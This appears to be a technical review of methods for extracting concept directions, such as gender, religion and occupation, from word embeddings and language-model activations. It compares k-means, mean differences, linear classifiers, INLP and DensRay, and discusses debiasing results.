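Rathore and colleagues call the mean difference the "2-means method", which is easy to confuse with k-means clustering. The "2 means" are the averages of two groups that the researcher has already labelled. K-means is a procedure for data without labels. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. (The name of *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) is misleading in a similar way, since that method removes the first principal component of the most biased words.)

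It is possible to run k-means with two clusters on unlabelled words and use the line between the centres as the concept direction. K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance W between the vectors and their centres. For clusters of sizes n_1 and n_2 with centres c_1 and c_2,

T = W + (n_1 n_2 / (n_1 + n_2)) ‖c_1 − c_2‖²

where T is the total squared distance of all the vectors from their common average. T is the same for every split, so making W small means making the second term large. K-means therefore favours the split with the widest gap between averages, allowing for the sizes of the clusters, whatever the gap represents.

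In the earlier example, the first coordinate reflects frequency and the second gender, with "she" at (6, 1), "he" at (6, −1), "niece" at (0, 1) and "nephew" at (0, −1). Splitting the words by frequency gives W = 4, and splitting them by gender gives W = 36. The best clusters are therefore the common words and the rare words, and the direction between their centres is (1, 0), the frequency axis. With gender labels, the averages are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the direction between them is (0, 1), the gender axis.

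Pooled PCA made the same mistake on these words because the two methods are related. *Solving clustering as ill-posed problem* (2022) cites a proof by Ding and He that the principal components solve a relaxed version of the k-means problem, in which cluster membership is a matter of degree. So k-means without labels relies on the same assumption as pooled PCA, that the words vary more in the concept than in anything else.

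When this assumption holds, the clusters can work well. *Representation Engineering* (2023) tested several directions in the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, a language model, as it processed short scenarios of varying desirability. One was the line between the centres of two k-means clusters. The tests measured whether each direction could classify new scenarios, whether adding it changed the tone of the model's text, and whether removing it reduced accuracy. The k-means direction had a strong effect in all three tests, though the labelled mean difference did best overall. A classifier direction classified most accurately but barely changed the model's behaviour. The data suited k-means because the scenarios came from pairs that differed in desirability, the prompt asked about it, and the first principal component dominated the variance.

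Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, show how easily this can go wrong. They used two-cluster k-means, among other methods, to separate positive from negative film reviews in the activations of Chinchilla-70B, and it was accurate with ordinary prompts. When they added either "banana" or "shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and the clusters matched the added word instead. A plot of the activations still showed a less prominent grouping by sentiment, which the clustering missed. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the clusters matched her opinion.

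When k-means is run on word vectors, the clusters depend on which words are included. Swinger and colleagues ran it on thousands of first names and got clusters that differed in gender, ethnicity and age at once. On 30,000 common lower-case words, the same procedure produced topics such as food, sports and occupations. Neither result gives a direction for gender alone. The researcher also has to work out what each cluster represents, so the method still needs labels. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), which uses cluster centres as concept vectors, matches each labelled concept to the cluster that detects it best.

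### Subgroups, outliers and frequency

An average can hide differences within a group. In Swinger and colleagues' clusters of names from the Google News vectors, two clusters were each 98% female, but their average birth years were 1983 and 1968. A third was 89% female and 48% Black, and a fourth was 56% female and 70% Hispanic. The average of all women's names describes none of these clusters exactly, and it gives the most weight to whichever kind of name is most common in the seed list.

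This matters most if gender shifts vectors differently in different subgroups. Suppose the difference between women's and men's names is (1, 2) in one subgroup and (1, −2) in another. The mean difference is (1, 0), which captures what the subgroups share but misses the larger part of the shift in both. Paired PCA would return (0, 1), which captures the larger part but puts women at opposite ends in the two subgroups. A defender of averages can recommend computing a direction for each subgroup and averaging them only if they agree. If they disagree as much as they do here, no single direction can represent the shift well in both subgroups.

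A second objection is that one unusual word can move an average a long way. If "sister" in the first table were at (7, 34) instead of (7, 4), the mean difference would turn by 25 degrees. The paired PCA direction would turn by 29, because PCA squares the differences and so gives long ones even more weight. Swinger and colleagues limit how far any one word can move the result by scaling all word vectors to length one before averaging.

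Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested how bad examples affect steering in three language models. They credit the difference of means to Dev and Phillips, and Phillips is also a co-author of the 2026 paper. In steering, researchers average a model's activations over responses that show a trait, such as power-seeking, subtract the average over responses that don't, and add the result to the model's activations to strengthen the trait. Anderson and colleagues corrupted part of a training set of 800 response pairs, and steering still mostly worked when up to 10–20% of the data was bad.

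Corrupting the data with random text did little harm. Swapped labels mainly shortened the mean difference, as expected, because reversing a fraction p of the pairs shrinks the average to about 1 − 2p times its length but leaves it pointing roughly the same way. This hardly matters for a concept direction, which we scale to length one anyway. Examples of some other trait did the most harm, because they tilted the direction and could make the model show that trait too.

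Anderson and colleagues could often repair the damage with an estimator by Lee and Valiant, which gives less weight to points far from the centre. Most other robust estimators did not help, and Lee and Valiant's was less reliable when the two traits had similar directions. These results are reassuring for large datasets, but in a list of ten seed words, one bad word is 10% of the data, so choosing the words carefully is probably better protection.

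Frequency is a harder problem, because it can affect a whole group. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, scored words by WEAT's measure of association, with eight female and eight male words as the attributes. Up to the scaling of the vectors, this score is the projection onto the mean difference. In Wikipedia, frequent words tended to score as male. To test whether this reflected how people write, they shuffled all the words in the corpus and trained new vectors. No word can have a gendered context in shuffled text, yet frequent words still scored as male, with both skip-gram and GloVe. A measure computed directly from co-occurrence counts had no clear dependence on frequency.

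Valentini and colleagues suggest that the cause is the unequal frequency of the gendered words themselves. "He" appears 11.8 million times in their corpus and "she" 3.5 million times. Pairing the words would not solve this, because "brother" and "son" are also more common than "sister" and "daughter", and "man" is almost twice as common as "woman", although Ethayarajh and colleagues say that "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora. Many of the differences between paired words therefore share an effect of frequency, which can remain in the first principal component as well as in the average.

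One way to handle this is to choose groups of words that are equally common, which is easier when the words don't have to be paired. Another is to remove the effect of frequency first, which *Double-Hard Debias* does by deleting one principal component of the whole vocabulary before computing the gender direction. To choose the component, the researchers deleted each candidate in turn, removed the gender direction, and ran k-means on 1,000 words that were strongly gendered in the original vectors. For GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, deleting the second component made the clusters match gender much less closely.

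## The view that a concept is whatever separates two groups: classifier directions

To test whether word vectors carry information about gender, we can find a rule that predicts gender from the vectors of words whose gender we know, then count how often it is right on new words. The simplest such rule is a linear classifier. It has a weight vector w and a constant b, and it labels a word with vector x as female if w·x + b is positive and male if it is negative. The boundary is the set of points where w·x + b is zero, and w is perpendicular to it. The classifier direction, which Rathore and colleagues call the "classification normal", is w scaled to length one. Like the mean difference, it requires two groups of words, but the words don't have to be paired and the groups don't have to be the same size.

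If accuracy is the criterion, no other direction can beat the best linear classifier, by definition. The reason the others can fall short is that a classifier is able to cancel irrelevant variation. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging paper, has a simple example of this, which its two brain connections illustrate and which carries over to words. Let the first coordinate of a vector be gender (+1 or −1) minus some effect of topic, and let the second be the topic effect alone:

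| Word | Gender | Topic effect | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| duchess | +1 | 3 | (−2, 3) |
| waitress | +1 | −3 | (4, −3) |
| duke | −1 | 3 | (−4, 3) |
| waiter | −1 | −3 | (2, −3) |

The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean-difference direction is (1, 0). Paired PCA gives the same direction. A boundary halfway between the averages along that direction puts "duchess" with the male words and "waiter" with the female words. Adding the two coordinates gives +1 for both female words and −1 for both male ones. A classifier with w = (1, 1) therefore makes no mistakes, although the second coordinate on its own contains no information about gender.

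### Three ways to draw the boundary

Classifiers differ in what they minimise. For labels y_i of +1 and −1, a linear support vector machine (SVM) minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b))

The sum penalises words that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and all other words add nothing. The gap between the groups, called the margin, is 2/‖w‖ wide, so a shorter w means a wider margin. The constant C sets the trade-off between a wide margin and few errors. If the groups are separable and C is large, the SVM direction points across the widest gap between them.

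Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that in this case only the words on the outside of each group matter. The six words from the earlier table (she, woman and sister against he, man and brother) are an extreme example, because only two of them determine the SVM direction. These are the closest words from opposite groups, "she" at (4, 3) and "brother" at (3, 1). The SVM direction is their difference, (1, 2), scaled to length one, and it is 10 degrees from the mean difference. The outlier that turned the mean difference by 25 degrees, "sister" at (7, 34), doesn't change the SVM direction. But moving "brother" by one unit, to (4, 1), turns the SVM direction by 27 degrees and the mean difference by only 3.

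Logistic regression predicts a probability, p(female | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), and is fitted by minimising the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. Its weight vector w is the direction in which the log-odds of "female" rise fastest. Every word influences w, but the influence is tiny for words far on the correct side of the decision boundary.

Fisher's discriminant uses the averages and the spread of the groups. It minimises the variance within the groups relative to the gap between them, or in other words maximises

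(w·(f̄ − m̄))² / (wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the within-group covariance matrix. Along the first coordinate of the duchess example, the gap is 2 and the variance within each group is 9, so the ratio is 4/9. Along (0.71, 0.71) the gap is smaller, 1.41, but the variance is zero and the ratio has no limit. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, note that the method assumes groups with normal distributions and the same covariance. When that is true, no classifier of any kind can do better on average. Fitting the labels by least squares gives the same direction, according to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026).

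The ½‖w‖² in the SVM is a regulariser, a penalty that discourages large weights. Researchers often add one to logistic regression too. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, explain that penalising squared weights amounts to assuming that the weights follow a normal distribution. Penalising absolute values assumes a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero. The penalty's strength affects both the length and the direction of w. With a very strong penalty on squared weights, the logistic regression direction approaches that of the mean difference. As the penalty weakens, words near the boundary have more influence. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found that classifier directions depend on the strength of the penalty and on the random seed, especially when data are scarce.

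### Twenty seed words in 300 dimensions

A typical list of seed words contains very little data. A linear classifier can separate 20 words perfectly by solving w·x_i = y_i for each word, which gives 20 equations in 300 unknowns. Unless one of the vectors is a linear combination of the others, a solution exists whatever the labels are. The classifier can therefore fit any of the about a million ways to divide the 20 words into two groups, including random ones. With random labels, a perfect fit only becomes unlikely when there are more than about twice as many words as dimensions, or 600 words here. A perfect score on the seed words is therefore not evidence that the classifier has found gender.

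Separating the seed words also doesn't determine the direction. If w separates them, adding a vector perpendicular to all 20 leaves their scores the same but can change the score of "nurse" to almost anything. The SVM avoids this by choosing the shortest w that satisfies the margin, which has no such perpendicular part. This rule is sensible, but it comes from the method, not from the words. Fisher's discriminant fails without a regulariser, because 20 words in two groups vary around their averages in at most 18 dimensions, and in the other 282 the denominator of its ratio is zero.

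Logistic regression without a regulariser has a related problem. Once w separates the groups, doubling w and b always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite a proof that, under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the direction of w still converges to the SVM's. They got clearly different directions with Adam, another common training algorithm.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues worked with photographs, using the activations of ResNet50, an image-recognition network. For each of 148 objects, they trained a logistic regression classifier on 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that did not. Every classifier separated its training pictures perfectly. Accuracy on new pictures averaged 81%, so the classifiers had learned a pattern that generalised, but it might not have been the object. To test this, the researchers collected pictures without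 horses that the horse classifier had labelled as horses, and trained a second classifier to tell these from other pictures without horses. They did the same for each object. The second classifiers were trained without any labelled examples of the object, yet they recognised it with 74% accuracy, and their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with the originals.

Some of that similarity arises because the first classifier chose the training pictures for the second. But the result shows that things that merely accompany an object, such as its usual surroundings, can account for much of a classifier's accuracy. The same could happen with words if, for example, the female seed words were mostly about family and the male ones mostly about work. Testing on new words reveals overfitting, but it won't reveal this problem if the new words have the same imbalance.

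### From one direction to many

A good classifier direction may not be the only one that carries the concept. Naowarat and colleagues tested this on short biographies converted into vectors with BERT, an early language model. Gender was as easy to predict from the logistic-regression direction as from the full vector. A method designed for erasing concepts found a different direction from which gender was just as easy to predict.

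Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this redundancy into a procedure, Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP). (The nullspace of w is the set of vectors perpendicular to it.) They applied it to GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words as follows:

1. Label the words. They projected the vocabulary onto he − she and took the 7,500 words furthest towards each end, plus 7,500 neutral words close to zero. About half of these were for training, and the rest for development and testing.
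2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels. They used an SVM with a penalty on squared weights.
3. Remove the classifier direction from every vector by projection.
4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat.
5. Stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. In this experiment they ran 35 rounds.

With two labels, each round adds one direction, perpendicular to all the earlier ones. If training starts from w = 0, each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training vectors to w. After the first projection, these vectors have no component along the first direction, so the second w has none either. After n rounds, the removed directions span an n-dimensional concept subspace.

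Before INLP, a linear SVM distinguished the male and female words with 100% accuracy, as expected, because their positions on he − she determined their labels. After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy was 49.3%. Ravfogel and colleagues also compared ten rounds of INLP with removing the difference vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten word pairs. INLP reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the difference vectors reduced it only to 80.7%. Since she–he is one of the ten pairs, most of the remaining accuracy must come from other features that accompany the labels.

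Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that directions learned from data are better than hand-picked ones, because people cannot imagine all the subtle ways in which vectors encode gender. That is plausible, but the INLP classifiers learned from about 11,000 words labelled in the same way as the test words, while the hand-picked directions came from ten pairs of words. The result is good evidence that ten pairs are not enough to remove all the gender information a classifier can use, but weaker evidence that classifiers make better use of the same words.

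They also infer that the gender subspace has dozens to hundreds of dimensions. For biographies, they trained 100 to 300 classifiers, depending on the type of vector. But the number of rounds can exceed the number of dimensions in which the concept varies. In the duchess example, changing a word from male to female always adds (2, 0), so gender varies in one dimension. INLP first removes the classifier direction (0.71, 0.71), which moves the female words to (−2.5, 2.5) and (3.5, −3.5) and the male words to (−3.5, 3.5) and (2.5, −2.5). The group averages still differ, and a second classifier can get three of the four words right. Removing its direction as well leaves nothing, so INLP returns the entire two-dimensional space as the gender subspace. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the GloVe experiment and report that 10 to 15 rounds are needed. They argue that an SVM removes too little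 at a time because it ignores the words inside each group.

### Densifier, DensRay and SVMs

A fairer comparison would give every method the same labelled words. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (Dufter and Schütze, 2019) does this for linear SVMs and two methods that find a direction by comparing pairs of words.

The older of these is Densifier, which Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016) introduced in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*. It rotates the whole embedding so that one coordinate, or a few, holds a chosen concept such as sentiment. Training aims to place words with the same label close together on that coordinate and words with different labels far apart. The rotation preserves all distances and cosine similarities between words in the full embedding. In one test, Rothe and colleagues trained a classifier of tweets on 4 rotated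 coordinates instead of the original 400. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only from 62.3% to 60.8%. So a concept can be readable from a few coordinates even if many more hold traces of it, as INLP suggests for gender.

Densifier learns the rotation by gradient descent and has to correct it after every step, because the step leaves a matrix that is no longer a rotation. Dufter and Schütze found that this sometimes went badly wrong. Their own method, DensRay, squares the distances and thereby avoids the problem. For a single direction, it looks for the unit vector q that maximises

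α_1 Σ_different (q·(x − z))² − α_2 Σ_same (q·(x − z))²

The first sum runs over pairs of words x and z with different labels, and the second over pairs with the same label. The expression has the form qᵀAq, where A is a symmetric matrix, so the answer is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue, as in PCA. The method needs no gradual training, and further eigenvectors provide further directions.

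DensRay gives the same direction as the mean difference when the two groups are equal in size and α_1 = α_2, as in Dufter and Schütze's main comparison. Along q, the average squared distance between a female and a male word is the squared gap between the group averages plus the variances of both groups. For two words from the same group, it is twice that group's variance. Averaged over the two equal groups, this is the sum of their variances. Subtracting this from the first average cancels the variances and leaves (q·(f̄ − m̄))², which is largest when q is the mean-difference direction. With unequal groups, the variances do not cancel completely, and the two directions can differ.

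The comparison therefore bears on the choice between averages and classifiers. Dufter and Schütze trained each method on part of a lexicon of labelled words and used the direction to rank the remaining words by sentiment or by concreteness. They scored the ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table also includes support vector regression (SVR), a relative of the SVM that predicts a number instead of a label:

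| Lexicon | Densifier | DensRay | SVR | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Czech | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Sentiment, German | 0.636 | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.677 |
| Sentiment, Spanish | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.571 | 0.576 |
| Sentiment, French | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.555 | 0.565 |
| Sentiment, English news | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.627 | 0.625 |
| Sentiment, English Twitter (trial set) | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.618 | 0.637 |
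| Sentiment, English Twitter (test set) | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.619 | 0.636 |
| Concreteness, English | 0.599 | 0.602 | 0.655 | 0.641 |
| Average | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.613 | 0.618 |

The SVM beat DensRay on all eight, though only narrowly on English news. A defender of classifiers would predict this, although Dufter and Schütze call it surprising. The concreteness result is the most informative here because they split that lexicon at the median, so the groups were about equal in size and DensRay was in effect the mean difference. All the lexicons were large, however. Dufter and Schütze followed the set-up of earlier experiments by Rothe and colleagues, in which the training lists contained between about 800 and 14,000 words with usable vectors.

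Analogies are a test with much smaller lists. Given other pairs with the same relation, such as country and capital, the task is to find the partner of a new word. Dufter and Schütze trained a direction to separate the left-hand words from the right-hand ones, and then multiplied each candidate's position on it by its cosine similarity to the new word. They compared this with an earlier method that uses the probability from a logistic regression instead. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over the relations in Google's analogy test and in BATS, a harder collection of 40 relations:

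| Vectors and test | DensRay | SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText, Google | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| FastText, BATS | 60% | 60% | 61% |
| Google News, Google | 88% | 85% | 87% |
| Google News, BATS | 48% | 46% | 45% |

The classifiers have lost their advantage, perhaps because a few dozen words are too few for a classifier to learn which variation to cancel. Dufter and Schütze suggest instead that DensRay benefits from using the differences within each group, but those differences cancel out when the groups are equal in size, as they roughly are here. The differences in this table are small in any case and could be chance.

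### Reading a concept and finding where it varies

The main objection to classifiers is that a direction that predicts a concept may differ from the direction in which the concept varies. In brain imaging, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* warns that classifiers often give weight to sources with no relevant signal because doing so cancels correlated noise. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) gives the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates to decide where to remove tissue. Weights that predict the function well could point the surgeon to the wrong place.

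*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* distinguishes a "pattern", which best predicts the vector from the concept, from a "filter", which best predicts the concept from the vector. For two groups, the pattern is the difference between the group means, up to scale, and the filter is the direction of a least-squares classifier. In the duchess example, the pattern is (1, 0) and the filter is (0.71, 0.71). Adding (1, 1), which points along the filter, to "duke" makes the classifier label it female, but moves it to (−3, 4), which is not the vector for "duchess".

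Pahde and colleagues show that changing the scale of a coordinate can make the classifier direction and the mean difference disagree more. If we multiply the first coordinate of the duchess example by 1,000, the classifier's weight on it shrinks to a thousandth, so the classifier direction becomes almost exactly (0, 1), along the coordinate that contains no gender. The mean difference still points along (1, 0). Ordinary word vectors don't have such unequal coordinates, and rescaling them before training would help, but the example shows that a large weight on a coordinate doesn't mean the coordinate contains the concept.

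To test this on trained networks, Pahde and colleagues inserted known concepts into images, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin, and recorded how the activations changed. The mean difference was closer to this change than an SVM direction in every layer they examined, while the SVM separated the images better. The mean difference's closer match is not surprising, since they defined the true direction as a difference between activations with and without the concept, but that is a reasonable definition of the direction in which a concept varies. A classifier and the mean difference can nearly agree when the groups are far apart. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), logistic regression and the mean difference had a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more for compassion in two language models, but 0.80 for honesty in one of them.

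A defender of classifiers can reply that none of this matters for detection. People weigh a cat by standing on the scales with it and subtracting their own weight, which they need to know even though it reveals nothing about the cat. Someone who wants to know whether vectors carry gender, or which words a model treats as female, needs the most accurate reading, whichever coordinates it uses. The results of Naowarat and colleagues support this. They compared five ways of finding a concept subspace in HuBERT, a speech model. Logistic regression and Fisher's discriminant kept the most information about both speech sounds and speakers, although a lot remained outside the subspaces.

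The reply holds only while the irrelevant variation stays the same. The classifier in the duchess example works because the second coordinate exactly matches the topic effect in the first. If the two were unrelated in a new set of words, using the second coordinate would add noise, and the mean difference would measure gender more accurately. The reply also doesn't apply to editing, where the aim is to change a word's gender without changing its topic.

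## The view that one direction is not enough

PCA, averages and classifiers can give different directions for the same concept, but their users mostly look for a single direction. Rathore and colleagues note that PCA can return several directions for a concept and that researchers rarely use more than one. Bolukbasi and colleagues found one dominant component in their ten gender pairs, but even they allowed that gender could take up more dimensions. Critics who think one direction is not enough can mean three things, which the literature often doesn't distinguish.

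The vector from male to female words may differ so much between groups of words, as in the earlier example of two subgroups of names, that describing gender requires a plane rather than a single direction.

Embeddings can encode a concept nonlinearly. Suppose the female words are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the male words are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The product of a word's two coordinates is 1 if the word is female and −1 if it is male, but both groups average (0, 0) and no straight line separates them.

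Neutral words such as "nurse" and "receptionist" may be close because they appear in similar contexts. If so, they will stay close after we remove every difference between "she" and "he".

Removing more directions helps only if the problem is that gender spans several dimensions. Even if all gender pairs differed by exactly the same vector, associations among neutral words could remain after that direction was removed.

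### What is left after removing a gender direction

The best-known evidence that one direction is not enough comes from Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They examined two embeddings that other researchers had edited to reduce gender bias. One was the Google News embedding after Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed their gender direction from the neutral words. The other was GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in the last coordinate.

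Gonen and Goldberg left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and projected the rest onto he − she in the unedited vectors. They took the 500 words at each end. The female list included "petite", "breastfeeding" and "sassy", and the male list included "rookie", "burly" and "training camp". Then they ran k-means with two clusters and checked how well the clusters matched the two lists. They also took the 2,500 most extreme words from each end, trained an SVM with a curved boundary on 1,000 of them, and tested it on the other 4,000.

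| Accuracy | Google News, original | Google News, edited | GloVe, standard | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| SVM | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

They also counted the male-leaning words among each occupation's nearest neighbours. In the Google News vectors, this count correlated with the occupation's original bias at 0.747 before the edit and 0.606 after it.

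A little algebra shows why the edit changes so few neighbours. If we remove a unit direction v from the vectors x and y, their dot product becomes

x'·y' = x·y − (v·x)(v·y)

For two word vectors of length one that both have a projection of 0.3, which is large, the edit lowers the dot product by only 0.09. For two typical occupations, with projections of about 0.08, it lowers it by 0.006. So words that were neighbours before the edit nearly always remain neighbours.

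To explain why this result matters in practice, Gonen and Goldberg imagine a program that learns from past hiring decisions to favour men. It can do this without the words "he" and "she" by learning from other words that tend to appear in men's applications. They conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's bias but does not determine it.

The experiments do not show that gender itself has many dimensions. The words come from the two extremes of he − she, which also differ in subject. Several of the male words are about sport ("teammates", "knee surgery"), while the female words include "watercolors" and "diets", so k-means may be separating sport from family and fashion.

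We should also expect some information about almost any concept to remain after we remove its direction v. Let S be the covariance matrix of the whole vocabulary and u any direction at right angles to v. The covariance between a word's positions on u and v is uᵀSv. This is zero for every such u only if Sv is a multiple of v, which means that v is a principal component of the whole vocabulary. Otherwise, the rest of the vector partly predicts the coordinate that we removed. How well it does so has to be measured, and Gonen and Goldberg did not run the same test on an unrelated direction, which would be the natural comparison.

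A smaller problem is that they chose the words by projection onto he − she, but Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the first principal component of ten pairs. Any part of he − she outside that component was still in the vectors.

### Concepts with many classes

The case for several dimensions is much stronger for concepts such as religion and nationality, which have many classes instead of two opposites. Suppose that the words for three religions are at equal distances from one another:

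| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| Christian | (2, 0) |
| Jewish | (−1, 1.73) |
| Muslim | (−1, −1.73) |

Both coordinates have variance 2 and their covariance is zero, so the variance is the same in every direction and PCA cannot single one out. The direction (1, 0) gives "Jewish" and "Muslim" the same position. The direction (0, 1) separates them but puts "Christian" halfway between, as if Christianity were a mixture of the other two. In general, the averages of k classes can span up to k − 1 dimensions, because their deviations from the overall mean sum to zero. They may span fewer, for example if nationalities differ mainly by region.

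Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended paired PCA to concepts with more than two classes. Their seed words come in sets with one word for each class. They subtract each set's mean from its words, pool the results, and keep the first few principal components, using the eigenvalues to help decide how many. When each set has two words, this is the midpoint version of paired PCA.

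Manzini and colleagues point out the drawback that a subspace for several classes has no extremes like the male and female ends of a gender direction. In a religion subspace, the length of a word's component measures how much the word has to do with religion, but not which religion.

They tested the method on word2vec vectors trained on posts by American users of Reddit, a discussion site. In one test they gave each religion its own direction, the religion's vector minus the average over all the religions. For each occupation, they counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbours leaned towards a religion, and correlated this count with the occupation's original lean. These are the correlations after removing zero to three components:

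| Religion word | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jew | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.718 | 0.736 |
| christian | 0.925 | 0.835 | 0.825 | 0.832 |
| muslim | 0.858 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.712 |

Removing a second component lowers all three correlations, and removing a third barely changes them. This is as expected if three religions take up two dimensions, although the changes are small. Most of each correlation remains however many components are removed, so here too, neutral words are still associated with each other after the concept subspace is removed.

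### How quickly the components shrink

Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, compared gender, nationality and religion directly. For each concept they calculated the size of the later principal values as a fraction of the largest one. They did this for GloVe and for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. (That layer ignores the rest of the sentence and works like an ordinary embedding.) The last column is the cosine similarity between two versions of the concept's main direction:

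| Embedding and concept | Second | Third | Fourth | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, gender | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| GloVe, nationality | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| GloVe, religion | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| ELMo, gender | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ELMo, nationality | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| ELMo, religion | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Religion in GloVe fits the view that some concepts need more than one direction. The wording elsewhere in Dev and colleagues' paper suggests that the principal values are singular values. If so, we square them to compare variances, and the second component for religion has half the variance of the first. Dev and colleagues therefore used two components for religion and one for nationality.

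Nationality in GloVe is more puzzling, because its values fall fastest at the start but its direction is the least stable. A steep fall means that one axis dominates in a given list of words, but another list may have a different axis. The first component of all 40 nationality words has a cosine of 0.56 with the first component of eight of them, which is an angle of 56 degrees. Removing the eight-word direction would leave 83% of the length of the 40-word direction. Two separate lists might agree even less, since the eight words are also in the longer list.

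The cosines for gender come from a different comparison, between he − she and the main direction of a longer list of gendered words, so they do not show that gender is more stable than nationality. Even with a cosine of 0.76, the two gender directions differ considerably, since removing one would leave 65% of the other's length. All the cosines are still far above the value of about 0.05 expected from random directions in 300 dimensions.

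The order of the concepts also differs between the two embeddings. Nationality has the smallest second value in GloVe and the largest in ELMo, so the number of dimensions depends on the embedding as well as the concept.

Dev and colleagues then removed the subspaces and tested the effect on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The model should label the pair "The evil person crashed a car" and "The French person crashed a car" neutral. Removing one nationality direction from GloVe raised the share of such pairs the model labelled neutral from 76% to 89%. Removing one from the first layer of ELMo lowered the share from 78% to 75%. They tried other word lists, including names of countries, without success. They suspect that ELMo's later layers may reintroduce the bias from context, so the failure is not clear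 evidence that nationality needs more directions.

### Occupation

*OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) finds a direction for occupation by taking the first principal component of the vectors for ten words: "scientist", "doctor", "nurse", "secretary", "maid", "dancer", "cleaner", "advocate", "player" and "banker". It is not obvious what this direction represents. Ordinary PCA subtracts the average of the ten vectors, which removes most of what the words have in common. The first component is then an axis along which jobs differ from one another, not one that separates jobs from other things. Without the subtraction, the component will lie close to the average vector, which represents a different concept.

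*The presence of occupational structure in online texts* (2020) looked for the main factors behind the positions of occupation words in several embeddings. In one trained on Wikinews articles, the first factor had a correlation of 0.78 with a standard index of occupational status. The second and third factors were also stable, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.82 between embeddings from two corpora. A single direction for occupation may therefore be mostly a direction for status, and it leaves out other stable differences between jobs.

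The occupation direction also depends heavily on which words are chosen, because there are only ten. "Player" and "advocate" have other common meanings. "Nurse", "secretary" and "maid" are stereotypically female as well as lower in status than "doctor" and "banker", so the direction could mix status with gender. This is a problem for OSCaR, which rotates word vectors within the plane of the gender and occupation directions to bring the two to right angles. If the occupation direction already contains gender because of the word list, OSCaR will correct for the choice of words as well as for the bias.

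OSCaR nevertheless did well on WEAT. For stereotypically male and female occupations, the score fell from 1.768 to 0.235, compared with 0.618 when Dev and colleagues only removed he − she. For words about work and home, and for words about maths and art, OSCaR was no better than removing he − she. So the noisy direction seems to capture something about occupations. But the test had only six occupations, and although the paper describes the word lists used to find and test the direction as disjoint, "nurse" is in both.

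### Is gender an exception?

Gender is the concept for which a single direction is most plausible. Dev and Phillips projected their whole vocabulary of 100,000 words onto the ten-dimensional span of ten gender differences. The largest singular value was almost twice the second, and the rest declined gradually, so they settled on one direction. They also retrained GloVe after swapping the words of 75 gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she", throughout the corpus. In the retrained embedding, two components stood out. Dev and Phillips suggest that the swap changes explicit references to gender but misses implicit ones, which would mean that the usual single component combines explicit and implicit gender.

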